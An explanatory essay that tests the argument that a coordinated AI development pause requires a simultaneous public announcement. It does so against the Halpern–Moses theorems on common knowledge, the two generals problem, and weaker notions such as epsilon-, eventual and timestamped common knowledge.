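# Whether a coordinated AI pause needs a simultaneous public announcement, and what the Halpern–Moses theorem says about it

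## The claim and the two generals problem

An AI pause is a halt to specified AI development, for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. A pause is coordinated when competing developers stop together, each of them partly because the others do. The competitors in question are the labs, meaning the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. ("Pacing", a word much in use in 2026, means slowing down without a halt.)

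*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, is about groups of machines that can communicate only by sending messages. Halpern and Moses had presented a first version in 1984. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Halpern–Moses theorem is that a group cannot gain common knowledge of a new fact through messages that may be lost or may take any length of time to arrive. It is less clear than it looks whether this means that competing AI labs can start a pause only by announcing it publicly, all at the same moment.

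At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) quote this exchange and take it to suggest that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. In September, Amodei publicly called for pacing, and several rival lab heads supported him. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories of a July letter on pacing did not want a pause, though the companies wanted to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party's support. If several labs would stop provided the others did,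 how do they get from there to stopping?

### Two generals and a messenger

The standard model of this difficulty dates from the 1970s. A 1975 version was about two groups of gangsters. The database researcher Jim Gray changed them to generals in 1978, and Halpern and Moses use his version.

Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet. General A would like to attack the next day, but neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will attack with him. They can communicate only by a messenger who crosses the valley in the dark. The trip normally takes an hour, but he may get lost or the enemy may catch him. On this night he gets through every time. How long do the generals need to arrange their attack?

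The generals never manage to coordinate their attack. A sends the message "attack at dawn", and B receives it an hour later. A cannot tell that it arrived, and he knows that B will not attack without it, so A will not attack until he gets an acknowledgement. B sends one and it arrives, but B cannot tell that it did. He knows that A is waiting for it, so B will not attack until he hears that A has received it. A third message would settle B's doubt, but A would not know whether that message had arrived.

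So far this shows only that one obvious procedure fails. A short proof by induction, which Halpern and Moses describe as more or less folklore in their field, rules out all the others. It covers any fixed rules that determine what each general does from the messages he has received and the time on his clock. The rules must ensure that whenever one general attacks, the other attacks at the same time, and that nobody attacks if no message gets through. The induction is on the number of messages that arrive before an attack.

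With no deliveries there is no attack, by the second condition. Now suppose that *k* deliveries are never enough, but that the generals attack after *k* + 1. Take the last message to arrive, and say that A sent it. A hears nothing more before the attack, so he could not have told the difference if the enemy had caught that messenger and every later one. Following the same rules, he would still have attacked, and by the first condition B would have attacked too. Both generals would then have attacked after only *k* deliveries, which contradicts the supposition. So if *k* deliveries are not enough, *k* + 1 are not enough either, and since zero is not enough, no number is.

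Every message in the story arrives, but a general has to act on what he can rule out, and he can never rule out that his latest message failed to arrive.

### Levels of knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the failure with a hierarchy of states of knowledge. Two ground rules apply: nobody can know something false, and what a person knows depends only on what that person started out with and has observed since. Let φ stand for any statement of fact, and write *E*φ for "everyone in the group knows φ". Then *E*²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, *E*³φ adds another "everyone knows that" in front, and so on. Common knowledge of φ, written *C*φ, is the whole infinite series at once (∧ means "and"):

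*C*φ = *E*φ ∧ *E*²φ ∧ *E*³φ ∧ …

David Lewis brought the idea of common knowledge into philosophy in 1969, in a book about conventions, and the game theorist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical form in 1976.

Each message that crosses the valley lifts the generals by exactly one level. Take φ to be "A has proposed an attack at dawn".

| Messages delivered | Level reached | What is still missing |
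|---|---|---|
| 1: A's proposal | *E*φ | A does not know that B knows |
| 2: B's acknowledgement | *E*²φ | B does not know that A knows that B knows |
| 3: A's acknowledgement of that | *E*³φ | A does not know that his last message arrived |

After a hundred deliveries they stand at *E*¹⁰⁰φ, which is absurdly well informed by any ordinary measure, and they still cannot attack.

The generals need the entire series because a guaranteed joint attack brings common knowledge of the attack with it. Suppose they had rules that ensured neither ever attacked alone. A general who found himself attacking could then be sure that the other was attacking too. He could also be sure that the other general was sure of this, since the other can reason in the same way from the same rules, and the same reasoning applies at every further level. The messenger, however, can supply only a finite number of levels.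 *Common knowledge revisited*, a later and more compact treatment of the same puzzles, presents the attack as a case where common knowledge is truly necessary. It also points out that the definition seems odd, since each participant must apparently come to know infinitely many new things for a fact to become common knowledge.

### How an announcement can add something

People still seem to reach common knowledge, and a puzzle about muddy children shows how. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head." Then he asks several times whether either child can prove that they are muddy. The children are truthful and clever, and they answer at the same time.

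Both say no the first time and yes the second. Alice reasons, "If my forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud. After what Father said, he would have known he was muddy and said yes. He said no, so I must be muddy." Bob reasons the same way about Alice.

Alice could see the mud on Bob, and Bob could see the mud on Alice, so both knew that at least one of them was muddy before their father said so. Yet without his remark, they would have kept answering no however many times he asked his question. Alice would have learned nothing from Bob's first no, because if nobody had told him that at least one of them was muddy, he would have said no even if he had seen no mud on her.

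If φ now means "at least one of us is muddy", then *E*φ held before the father spoke, but *E*²φ did not. As far as Alice knew, she might be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and would not know φ. So Alice did not know that Bob knew φ. The announcement made *E*²φ true, along with every higher level of the hierarchy, because both children heard it, each saw the other hear it, and each knew that the other had seen this.

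In a variation that Halpern and Moses add, the father takes each child aside, without the other noticing, and tells them the same thing in private. This does not help the children. Similarly, suppose the head of each lab hears privately from every rival that the rival would stop if the rest did. All the lab heads then know that everyone is willing, but none of them necessarily knows what the others have heard.

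The two puzzles also require different levels of knowledge. Two muddy children need only the second level, and *k* muddy children need only level *k*, but no finite level is enough for the generals. An argument from the theorem that a pause needs a public announcement works only if the labs are like the generals, and much of the disagreement about the argument should be over whether they are.

### The argument for a simultaneous announcement

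Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Each lab will pause only if it is sure that the others pause at the same time.
2. An action of this kind requires common knowledge, among those who take it, that they are taking it.
3. Messages cannot create common knowledge if they travel over an unreliable channel, on which any message may fail to arrive, or over an asynchronous channel, on which messages arrive eventually but with no upper limit on the delay.
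4. The labs' private contacts are channels of one of these kinds.
5. A simultaneous public announcement does create common knowledge.

Therefore a coordinated pause needs a simultaneous public announcement.

The claim has some merit. It would explain how several lab heads could each sincerely want a joint halt, and be fairly confident that the others do too, yet all carry on. On this account, private assurances fail for the same reason the generals' messages do, and sending more of them does not help. The remedy, a joint public announcement at an agreed time, is also easier to arrange than a treaty or an inspection regime.

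The conclusion goes a little further than the premises. Premises 1 to 4 imply that private contacts cannot start a pause, and premise 5 adds that an announcement can supply the missing common knowledge. The claim that an announcement is *necessary* also assumes that nothing else could supply it. A law that halts certain work everywhere on a fixed date is an obvious candidate. The labs also may not need to make separate announcements at the same time. The father alone spoke, once, to everyone, and one public document signed by every lab might do the same job as several simultaneous press conferences.

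Nobody appears to have made this argument about AI labs in print, though several writers have come close, mostly by using the phrase "common knowledge" without the theorem. The five premises are a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe to derive the claim from the theorem.

The nearest case is a forum post by Karl von Wendt on how to avoid building an AI that nobody can control. He answers the objection that governments could never enforce a worldwide ban by arguing that people often coordinate without much enforcement, because they share an understanding of what everyone will do. Drivers stop at a red light partly to avoid a fine, but also because they expect other drivers to stop at theirs, and money has value only as long as people believe others will accept it. Von Wendt wants the leaders of the top labs to come together and agree to abandon the race. He writes that they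 must all understand that the race will probably end in a disastrous AI, and each must know that the others understand this too. He does not think this would be enough on its own, and also wants regulation to limit who is able to build such systems.

This resembles the five-premise argument in its remedy, but von Wendt's lab leaders need common knowledge of a danger, while the generals need common knowledge that they are both attacking now. He also uses the term more loosely than Halpern and Moses do. For instance, he writes of "false common knowledge", which is a contradiction in their system because nobody can know a falsehood. Much of what he describes is a widespread belief that people expect others to hold. The theorem doesn't cover such beliefs, though they may well be more useful to have than common knowledge.

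RAND, the American research institute, also focuses on common knowledge of the danger. In its model of the decision whether to speed up work on artificial general intelligence, the incentives keep favouring speed until there are coordination mechanisms grounded in common knowledge of the global risks. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) is more concerned with who will do what. Many labs have published policies that commit them to act when a model crosses some threshold of danger, but the paper finds no common knowledge of how the major actors would behave once those triggers fire. It proposes that labs, infrastructure operators and regulators show one another their if-then plans in advance, an exchange that includes no simultaneous step. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a 2026 blog post, applies the phrase to what happened inside the companies,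 where an open letter on slowing down made it common knowledge among staff that the executives approve of such views. None of these authors argues that labs must stop, or speak, at the same instant.

### Which premises are open to doubt

Premise 3 is the safest of the five, since Halpern and Moses proved it for channels that meet their definitions. Premise 2 is nearly as safe if "at the same time" means at exactly the same time and "sure" means certain. Any doubt about premise 2 comes from premise 1, which says that a pause requires this exact timing and certainty.

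A general who attacks alone loses his army, but a lab that stops alone loses some ground and can start again. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm can change its speed of development at any moment, including to resume after a pause. Even where stopping is final, as in their *Racing to Ruin*, rivals need not stop together. When the risk of disaster is high enough in that model, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. If each firm immediately sees what the other does, one can stop first, knowing the other will follow. But if news travels slowly enough, there are also outcomes in which both race forever. The model also gives premise 1 some support. When firms suspect that a rival may be of a type that never stops, stopping at a common date takes less trust than stopping first, at least in the cases on which *Racing to Ruin* concentrates.

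An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have developers pause in sequence rather than simultaneously. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work. Other developers then receive notice of the discovery and pause their own related work.

Premise 1 might also fail in the opposite direction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from the game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. If the labs are in that position, a lab that was sure its rivals would pause would still take the chance to pull ahead, and no state of knowledge would prevent this. The argument needs something closer to a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. Hassabis's answer in January fits a stag hunt, although the question was hypothetical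 and he gave up nothing by answering it.

Premise 4 is a claim about how labs communicate, and it seems strange because a few executives can phone each other, whereas the two generals must send messengers through an enemy-held valley. In *An easy coordination problem*, Katja Grace (2026) asks what the practical difficulty is, when some of the people apparently caught in the race say themselves that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. They could meet in one room. A defender of the premise can reply that competition law makes such a meeting risky, or that a promise made there reaches only the people present and not the boards and engineers who have to carry it out. But the theorem is about lost messages, and neither reply concerns those.

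Halpern and Moses themselves raise the difficulty with premise 5. Strictly speaking, they write, the father's announcement does not give his children common knowledge either, because there is always some uncertainty about exactly when each child takes in what he said. By that standard, a joint press conference fails just as the messenger does. A looser standard lets the press conference succeed, but a telephone call, or an email and a reply, might then succeed too. Even a perfect announcement makes common knowledge only of what the labs have said, not of what they are doing, whereas the generals can at least see at dawn whether the other army is moving.

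## What Halpern and Moses proved

The 1990 paper contains three impossibility theorems about common knowledge, and people who cite "the Halpern–Moses theorem" may mean any of them. The first covers messages that can get lost, the second covers messages that always arrive but may take any length of time, and the third covers agents who cannot tell the time with perfect precision. The third rules out far more than the other two. An argument about AI labs can look much better or worse depending on which theorem it uses.

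### Runs, histories and knowledge

Halpern and Moses write about processors in a network, but an agent in their model can be anything that sends and receives messages, such as a general or a lab. A *run* is a complete description of one way events could unfold from time 0 onwards. A *point* is a run *r* together with a time *t*. An agent's *local history* at a point is everything the agent has had a chance to observe by then: its starting state, the messages it has sent and received, and any clock readings.

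A *system* is the set of all possible runs. The channel's behaviour helps determine which runs are in the set. If the enemy can catch messengers, the system includes runs in which they are caught. If every trip takes exactly an hour, the system includes no runs in which a trip takes longer.

An agent knows φ at a point if φ is true at every point in the system where the agent has the same local history. Suppose General A sends a messenger to General B at midnight and has heard nothing by two o'clock. B received the message at one o'clock in one run, and the enemy caught the messenger in another. A's history at two o'clock is the same in both runs, so A does not know that B has the message, even if B does.

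This definition assumes that the agents know a great deal. They know everything that follows from their histories, whether or not they have worked it out. They also know whatever is true in every run, including how reliable the channel is and what rules the other agents follow, and all of this is common knowledge from the start. Real labs know much less about how their rivals make decisions. Assuming so much knowledge strengthens the impossibility results, because if perfect reasoners who know each other's rules cannot gain common knowledge, less well-informed agents have no better chance.

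The model can also be pictured as a graph in which a line joins two points whenever some member of the group has the same history at both. Then *E*φ (everyone knows φ) holds at a point if φ is true there and at every point one line away. *E*²φ holds if φ is true everywhere within two lines, and *C*φ (φ is common knowledge) holds if φ is true at every point reachable by a chain of lines of any length. So φ is not common knowledge at a point if even one chain leads from there to a point where φ is false.

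### Why everyone must find out at once

Common knowledge has a property that is hard to see in the infinite list of levels:

*C*φ ≡ *E*(φ ∧ *C*φ)

That is, φ is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both that φ is true and that φ is common knowledge. Halpern and Moses call this the fixed point axiom. From it they derive their Lemma 2, which is that the following three statements are equivalent:

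1. φ is common knowledge in the group.
2. Every member knows that φ is true and is common knowledge.
3. At least one member knows that φ is true and is common knowledge.

The third statement implies the first because nobody can know something false. If one member knows that φ is common knowledge, then φ is common knowledge, and all the other members know that it is. The members therefore all learn this at the same time.

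Suppose that time passes in steps, and that φ is not common knowledge at time *t* but is at *t* + 1. Suppose also that one member, Alice, has the same local history at both times. At *t* + 1 she knows that φ is common knowledge. What she knows depends only on her history, so she must have known this at *t* as well. But then φ was already common knowledge at *t*, which contradicts the assumption. Alice's history must therefore have changed between *t* and *t* + 1, and so must every other member's.

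The same reasoning applies to points in different runs. If at least one member has the same history at two points, then φ is common knowledge at both or at neither. Halpern and Moses state this separately as Lemma 3 and use it to prove Theorem 5 below, which concerns lost messages.

Ordinary knowledge can spread through a group one person at a time, but common knowledge has to reach the whole group simultaneously. This can happen without a message, since a tick on a clock that everyone can see changes all their histories together. It also doesn't have to happen in public. *Common knowledge revisited* includes a telephone conversation, along with a handshake and a simultaneous signing, among the standard ways for people to reach an agreement and make it common knowledge.

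### What a guaranteed joint attack requires

Premise 2 of the argument for a simultaneous announcement was that labs that will pause only together need common knowledge that they are pausing. Proposition 4 is the corresponding result for the two generals. Under any correct rules, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. As in the earlier proof, correct rules never let either general attack alone, and the rules are deterministic, meaning that a general's history and clock determine what he does.

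Let ψ be "both generals are attacking", and take any point where ψ is true. Halpern and Moses consider every other point at which A has the same history. A's rules are deterministic, so he attacks at all of those points. The rules are correct, so B attacks at all of them too. So ψ is true at every point that A cannot tell from the original one, which means A knows ψ. B knows ψ for the same reason.

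So wherever ψ is true, everyone knows ψ. In the picture of points and lines, this means that every line from a point where ψ is true leads to another such point. A chain of lines that starts at a joint attack therefore reaches only joint attacks, so ψ is common knowledge.

This proof depends heavily on the guarantee, though it does not mention messages. Suppose the rules led to a joint attack in all but one run in a thousand. There might then be a point where A attacks and B does not. If A could not tell that point from the present one, he would not know ψ, so the generals could still attack, but without common knowledge of ψ.

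The proposition is also about the moment of the attack. It does not imply that the generals need common knowledge of anything the day before, or that they would attack if they had it. For labs, the equivalent would be common knowledge that "we are all stopping now", which is much stronger than common knowledge that they have all promised to stop.

### Messages that may get lost

Halpern and Moses use the phrase "communication is not guaranteed" for any system that meets two conditions:

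- At any point in any run, it is possible that no more messages will ever arrive.
- If an agent receives nothing during some stretch of time, then as far as that agent can tell, nobody else received anything during that stretch either.

The second condition is stricter than it looks. An email system that always reported a failed delivery within an hour would not satisfy it, because after an hour without a report the sender could be sure the email had arrived.

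Theorem 5 compares any run *r*, at any time *t*, with a silent run that has the same starting states and clock readings but in which no messages arrive before *t*. By the theorem, φ is common knowledge at *t* in *r* if and only if it is common knowledge at *t* in the silent run. Messages can therefore neither create nor destroy common knowledge.

The proof is by induction on the number of messages that arrive in *r* before *t*. If none arrive, every agent has the same history in *r* as in the silent run, and the result follows from Lemma 3.

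Now suppose that the theorem holds for all runs with up to *k* arrivals, and that *r* has *k* + 1. Some member of the group, Carol, did not receive the last message to arrive. She has received nothing since it arrived, so by the second condition she cannot rule out another run, identical to *r* up to that moment, in which it did not arrive. This other run has at most *k* arrivals, so φ is common knowledge there if and only if it is common knowledge in the silent run. Carol has the same history in *r* and in this other run, so by Lemma 3, φ is common knowledge in both or in neither. Therefore, φ is common knowledge in *r* if and only if it is common knowledge in the silent run.

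For the generals, the proof produces a chain like the one below. Let φ be "A has proposed an attack", and suppose that three messages have arrived.

| What has happened | Who cannot rule out the next row |
|---|---|
| B has A's proposal, A has B's acknowledgement, and B has A's reply to that | A, who has no sign that his reply arrived |
| B has the proposal and A has the acknowledgement | B, who has no sign that his acknowledgement arrived |
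| B has the proposal | A, who has no sign that his proposal arrived |
| A has sent a proposal, but nothing has arrived | B, who has no sign that A sent anything |
| A has never proposed an attack | – |

φ is false in the last row, so it is not common knowledge in the first. A fourth delivery would only make the chain one row longer.

Theorem 5 and Proposition 4 together settle the generals' problem. The generals do not attack if no messages arrive, so in such a run it is never common knowledge that they are attacking. By Theorem 5, it is never common knowledge in any other run either, so by Proposition 4 they never attack. The older proof by induction had already shown this, but Theorem 5 applies to every fact and every group of two or more, whatever their purpose.

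Right after the proof, Halpern and Moses point out that some facts can still become common knowledge. If everyone has access to the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. The theorem allows this because the same thing happens in the silent run. It is easy to overstate the result by leaving out such facts. *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures* (2009) summarises it by stating that common knowledge is not attainable in a system where communication is not guaranteed, and Halpern and Moses say much the same in their own introduction.

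This exception also matters for plans made in advance. If the generals had agreed, before they parted, to attack at dawn on the tenth day, they could do so without sending any messages. They are stuck only because they start without a plan. Likewise, labs that had already firmly agreed to stop on a certain date could do so without further contact. Theorem 5 would not prevent this, but it is an obstacle for labs that start without an agreement and try to reach one through messages that may get lost.

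The model for Theorem 5 also has no events except messages and the passing of time, so it does not cover a flare that lights up the valley in front of both generals. A public announcement is more like the flare than the messenger, which is the best formal reason to think an announcement could succeed where private letters fail.

*Common knowledge revisited* explains why the difficulty remains even when common knowledge can be defined without an infinite series. Any real agent can be in only a finite number of different states, and in a system of such agents, common knowledge is equivalent to *E*ᵏφ for some large enough *k*. Theorem 5 still holds, so there is some finite level of knowledge that the agents cannot reach by sending messages. Roughly speaking, *k* is too large for them to count up to.

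### Messages that may take any length of time

Suppose that no message is lost, but that there is no limit on how long one may take. The first of the two conditions is then replaced by a weaker one: at any point, and for any length of time, it is possible that no message will arrive for that long. The second condition still holds, and the proof of Theorem 5 used only that condition, so the same proof works here. This gives Theorem 7, which has the same conclusion: φ is common knowledge in a given run if and only if it is common knowledge in a silent one.

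Guaranteed delivery does not help, because General A has to decide by dawn. He knows that B will get the message eventually, but at dawn he cannot rule out that his messenger is still on the road.

Premise 3 of the argument relies on both Theorem 5 and Theorem 7. Neither theorem applies to a channel on which messages always arrive within a known time limit, even if that limit is a month.

### A delay of at most one minute

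Halpern and Moses show that a known limit on delays does not make common knowledge easy to get. Their example has two processors, R2 and D2. It is common knowledge that every message from R2 reaches D2 either instantly or after exactly ε seconds. R2 sends D2 a message that D2 did not expect and that does not indicate when R2 sent it.

Let ε be one minute, and let φ be "R2 has sent the message". Suppose R2 sends the message at 12:00 and it takes the full minute to arrive.

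D2 receives the message at 12:01 and so knows φ. R2 cannot tell how long the message took, but by 12:01 R2 can be certain that it has arrived. So from 12:01 on, R2 knows that D2 knows φ.

D2 has to wait until 12:02 to know that R2 knows that D2 knows φ. As far as D2 can tell, the message may have arrived instantly, in which case R2 sent it at 12:01 and will not be certain it arrived until 12:02. R2 can work out that D2 has to wait one minute after receiving the message. Since D2 may have received it as late as 12:01, R2 also has to wait until 12:02 to know that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows φ.

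Each further repetition of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another minute. The *k*th repetition becomes true exactly *k*ε after R2 sends the message. By one o'clock there are sixty repetitions and by noon the next day there are 1,440, but common knowledge requires infinitely many, so R2 and D2 never reach it. They would not reach it even if ε were a nanosecond, which would allow a billion repetitions every second.

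The picture of points and lines shows the problem. Suppose it is 12:30. D2 cannot rule out that R2 sent the message at 12:01 and that it arrived at once. If R2 did send it then, R2 could not rule out that it arrived at 12:02. If it arrived then, D2 could not rule out that R2 sent it at 12:02. The chain continues, one minute at a time, until it reaches a run in which R2 does not send the message until 12:31, so φ is still false at 12:30.

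Replies do not help either. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) considers two players who write back and forth, with each message taking one or two seconds. In one possible history, the first player's messages always take one second and the second player's always take two. In another, these times are reversed. The first player cannot tell the two histories apart, since every round trip takes three seconds in both. The second player sees the same messages at the same intervals, but one second later in the second history. The players can find out how long a round trip takes, but not how that time divides between the two directions, so nothing new ever becomes common knowledge between them.

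R2 and D2 could act as if φ were common knowledge, R2 from the moment it sends the message and D2 from the moment it receives it. Halpern and Moses point out that R2 might then be wrong for up to a minute, because D2 might not have the message yet. Databases spread over several sites have the same problem when the sites record a transaction at slightly different times. During this "window of vulnerability", the records disagree, and any site that acts may be acting on a false belief about the others.

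### Two ways to repair it

A slow message could still produce common knowledge in this example. If it were common knowledge that every message took exactly one minute, φ would become common knowledge at 12:01. On receiving the message, D2 would know that R2 had sent it a minute earlier. R2 would know that D2 was receiving it at that moment, and each would know that the other could work this out. The same reasoning would apply if it were common knowledge that every message took exactly a year.

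The other repair leaves the delay uncertain but adds a shared clock and a timestamp on the message: "R2 is sending this at 12:00." The message may arrive at 12:00 or 12:01, so D2 is sure to have it by 12:01, and both processors can see when 12:01 comes. At that moment their histories change together and φ becomes common knowledge, even though R2 still does not know at which of the two times the message arrived.

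The repair needs both the clock and the date on the message. In the original example, even with a perfect clock, D2 would not have known when R2 sent the message. If the generals had both, and the messenger was certain to get through within an hour, one dated message in the evening would be enough to arrange an attack at dawn, and B would not have to acknowledge it.

Ben-Zvi (2011), in *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems*, works out which patterns of messages can create common knowledge when there is a shared clock and a known limit on every delay. In his example, WikiLeaks offers a secret to the New York Times and El País, and both papers must publish it simultaneously or not at all. Nobody can predict when the secret will become available. When it does, WikiLeaks sends a dated message to each paper. The message to the Times arrives after three units of time and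 the message to El País after five. Both papers must still wait until ten units have passed, because the message to El País could have taken that long and the Times can't tell that it arrived sooner.

In a second version, WikiLeaks also tells a middleman, who passes the secret to both papers. Both papers know the secret after three units, and after seven units each knows that the other knows. They still cannot safely publish until nine units, when the secret becomes common knowledge.

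Ben-Zvi proves that every simultaneous response to an unpredictable event requires some agent who hears about the event early enough that their messages are certain to reach everyone involved before the participants act. For labs that want to stop at the same moment, this is partly an argument for an announcement, since one source has to be able to reach everyone. But the messages can be private and arrive at different times, and the source can be one of the labs, so in this setting a simultaneous stop doesn't require a simultaneous or public announcement.

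### Clocks that are slightly wrong

The two repairs require an exactly known delay or a perfectly shared clock, and no real system has either. Theorem 8 covers systems with *temporal imprecision*, in which any agent could be running slightly behind the others without anyone being able to tell. For any run *r*, any time *t* and any two agents, Alice and Bob, such a system has another run in which Bob's history is the same at every moment up to *t*, while Alice's is the same but delayed by some tiny amount δ. The theorem is that in such a system, whatever is not common knowledge at time 0 never becomes common knowledge.

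The proof uses another chain, which starts at time *t* in run *r*. Bob has the same history at time *t* in the delayed run, so he cannot tell these two points apart. Alice's history at time *t* in the delayed run is the one she had at time *t* − δ in *r*, so she cannot tell those two points apart. Together, these two links lead from time *t* to time *t* − δ in *r*. Repeating them takes the chain back to time 0, so if φ was not common knowledge at time 0, it is not common knowledge at time *t*.

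Halpern and Moses show that slight uncertainty about when each agent starts up and how long each message takes is enough to cause temporal imprecision, even if both have known limits. For example, Alice could start a millisecond later, with her clock running a millisecond behind, messages to her taking a millisecond longer, and messages from her taking a millisecond less. Neither she nor anyone else would notice any difference.

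This theorem has none of the exceptions that Theorem 5 has. With temporal imprecision, it does not even become common knowledge that it is five o'clock. The flare over the valley does not create common knowledge either, because the generals may see it at very slightly different moments. The father's announcement to his muddy children also fails to create it, and Halpern and Moses conclude that, formally speaking, people cannot gain common knowledge of any new fact. Gonczarowski and Moses add that the ideas in an online video meeting do not become common knowledge among the participants, because their connection delays vary slightly. They also say that two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of the deal.

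Something has clearly gone wrong if a handshake does not create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses defend their definition, arguing that people get by without common knowledge because few activities need perfectly simultaneous coordination. Gonczarowski and Moses think the definition is at fault and offer a new one that does not require simultaneity.

The table sets out which result applies to which kind of channel.

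| Do messages always arrive? | How long do they take? | Clocks and dates | Can a message create common knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any length of time | Even with dates and a perfect shared clock | No (Theorem 5) |
| Yes | No upper limit | Even with dates and a perfect shared clock | No (Theorem 7) |
| Yes | Either 0 or ε | No date on the message | No (R2 and D2) |
| Yes | Exactly ε | No date needed | Yes, after ε |
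| Yes | At most ε | Dated message and a perfect shared clock | Yes, after ε |
| Yes | Uncertain, within known limits | Slightly uncertain clocks | No, and neither can anything else (Theorem 8) |

*Common knowledge revisited* suggests another way to deal with the last row, which is to measure time less finely. Suppose that each muddy child takes between eight and ten milliseconds to process what the father says. The children never gain common knowledge of it in a model that counts milliseconds, but they do in a model that divides time into rounds, one for each question or set of answers, because they all hear him in the same round. Which model to use depends on what the children have to do. If each child only has to say yes when they know that they are muddy, the same strategy works in both models, so the simpler one is good enough. The simpler model would not be good enough if they had to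 answer at exactly the same instant.

For an AI pause, a sensible unit of time might be a day. A Tuesday announcement that every lab is certain to hear that day would then create common knowledge by the end of the day, and so would a dated private email that every lab is certain to read that day. Counting in days removes the obstacle in Theorem 8 and the problem between R2 and D2, for public and private messages alike. Theorems 5 and 7 still apply, because counting in days doesn't help when a message may never arrive or may take any number of days. With days as the unit, the theorems give labs a reason to prefer an announcement only if their private messages can be lost undetected or have no known limit on delivery time.

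## Weaker kinds of common knowledge that messages can create

Counting time in days is one way to relax the standard. Halpern and Moses also relax it by keeping precise time but requiring less than common knowledge. Most joint action does not have to be perfectly simultaneous, so they define weaker states of knowledge to match the less tightly timed kinds.

### Changing one part of an equation

Put an unknown, *X*, in place of *C*φ in the fixed point axiom, *C*φ ≡ *E*(φ ∧ *C*φ), and it becomes an equation:

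*X* ≡ *E*(φ ∧ *X*)

Any statement that makes this true is a fixed point. There are many, including any statement that is always false, because nobody can know a falsehood. Common knowledge of φ is the *greatest* fixed point, meaning that every other one implies it. Halpern and Moses think this definition is closer than the infinite list to how common knowledge arises. When the father speaks, his children enter a single state rather than learning infinitely many facts one by one. In that state, each child knows that somebody is muddy and that they are all in it.

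Halpern and Moses define weaker kinds of common knowledge by replacing *E*, "everyone knows now", with a condition that is easier to meet, and again taking the greatest fixed point.

A group has *ε-common knowledge* of φ when each member knows φ at some moment within an interval of length ε that includes the present. This lets members coordinate actions that are sure to happen within ε of each other. Suppose a broadcast takes at least an hour to reach anyone, then reaches everyone within a minute. The first person to receive it knows that everybody else will have it within the minute, and that they can all reason the same way. So an hour after the broadcast goes out, it is ε-common knowledge that it went out, with ε equal to one minute. The long delay postpones ε-common knowledge but does not increase ε. R2 and D2 would never gain common knowledge of their one message, however long they waited,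 but they have ε-common knowledge of it as soon as R2 sends it.

This state has some odd properties because it concerns the near past and future as well as the present. If someone switches a machine off halfway through a minute, then within that minute everyone can know that it is running and everyone can know that it is not. These oddities disappear for facts that stay true once they are true, such as the fact that R2 has sent a message.

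For *eventual common knowledge*, it is enough that each member knows φ at some point. In the matching kind of joint action, if anyone acts, everyone else eventually does too.

The infinite list would not work as a definition of eventual common knowledge. Suppose the generals acknowledge each other's messages for ever and every messenger gets through. They will reach each level of knowledge at some point, so every item on an "eventual" version of the list is true from the start. Yet they never have eventual common knowledge that A favours attacking.

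*Timestamped common knowledge* requires each member to know φ when their own clock shows an agreed time *T*. Suppose that R2's and D2's clocks never differ by more than two minutes and that messages take at most one minute. R2 writes, "I am sending this at 12:00 on my clock, and it will reach you by 12:03 on both our clocks." The message is then timestamped common knowledge with *T* equal to 12:03, so each can act on it when their own clock shows that time. *T* can also be a step in a procedure, such as the end of the second round of a vote. Halpern and Moses think that timestamped common knowledge often suits designers of such systems better than true common knowledge.

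The strength of timestamped common knowledge depends on the clocks, and Theorem 12 gives three cases. If the clocks always agree, it is the same as common knowledge when they show *T*. If they are never more than ε apart, it implies ε-common knowledge. If the only guarantee is that each clock will show *T* at some time, it implies only eventual common knowledge.

A slow message can therefore still produce closely timed actions. If labs agreed by letter to stop at noon on the first of March, and their clocks differed by no more than a second, they would stop within a second of each other. The letters could take a week to arrive, provided the labs sent them early enough.

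### What lost and late messages still prevent

These weaker kinds of common knowledge don't solve the generals' problem, because their messages travel over an unreliable channel. Theorem 9 shows that if φ never becomes eventual common knowledge over such a channel when no messages arrive, it never does, no matter how many arrive. The same holds for ε-common knowledge.

Proposition 10 applies this to the attack. The generals no longer have to attack together, but if one attacks, the other must attack eventually, even if it takes him years. As before, neither attacks if no message gets through. Under any rules that guarantee both conditions, neither general ever attacks.

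To prove this, let ψ be "at least one general has started to attack". A general who attacks knows ψ. His rules guarantee that the other will attack too, so he also knows that both of them will know ψ at some time. So ψ is eventual common knowledge whenever anyone attacks. Nobody attacks in silence, so ψ is not eventual common knowledge then. By Theorem 9, it is therefore never eventual common knowledge.

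Unlimited time does not help because General B can learn of A's attack only from a messenger, who may never arrive. The proposition would not apply if B could see the other hilltop. It also does not apply to rules that only make it very likely that the second general will follow, which Halpern and Moses say are easy to devise if messages are likely enough to arrive.

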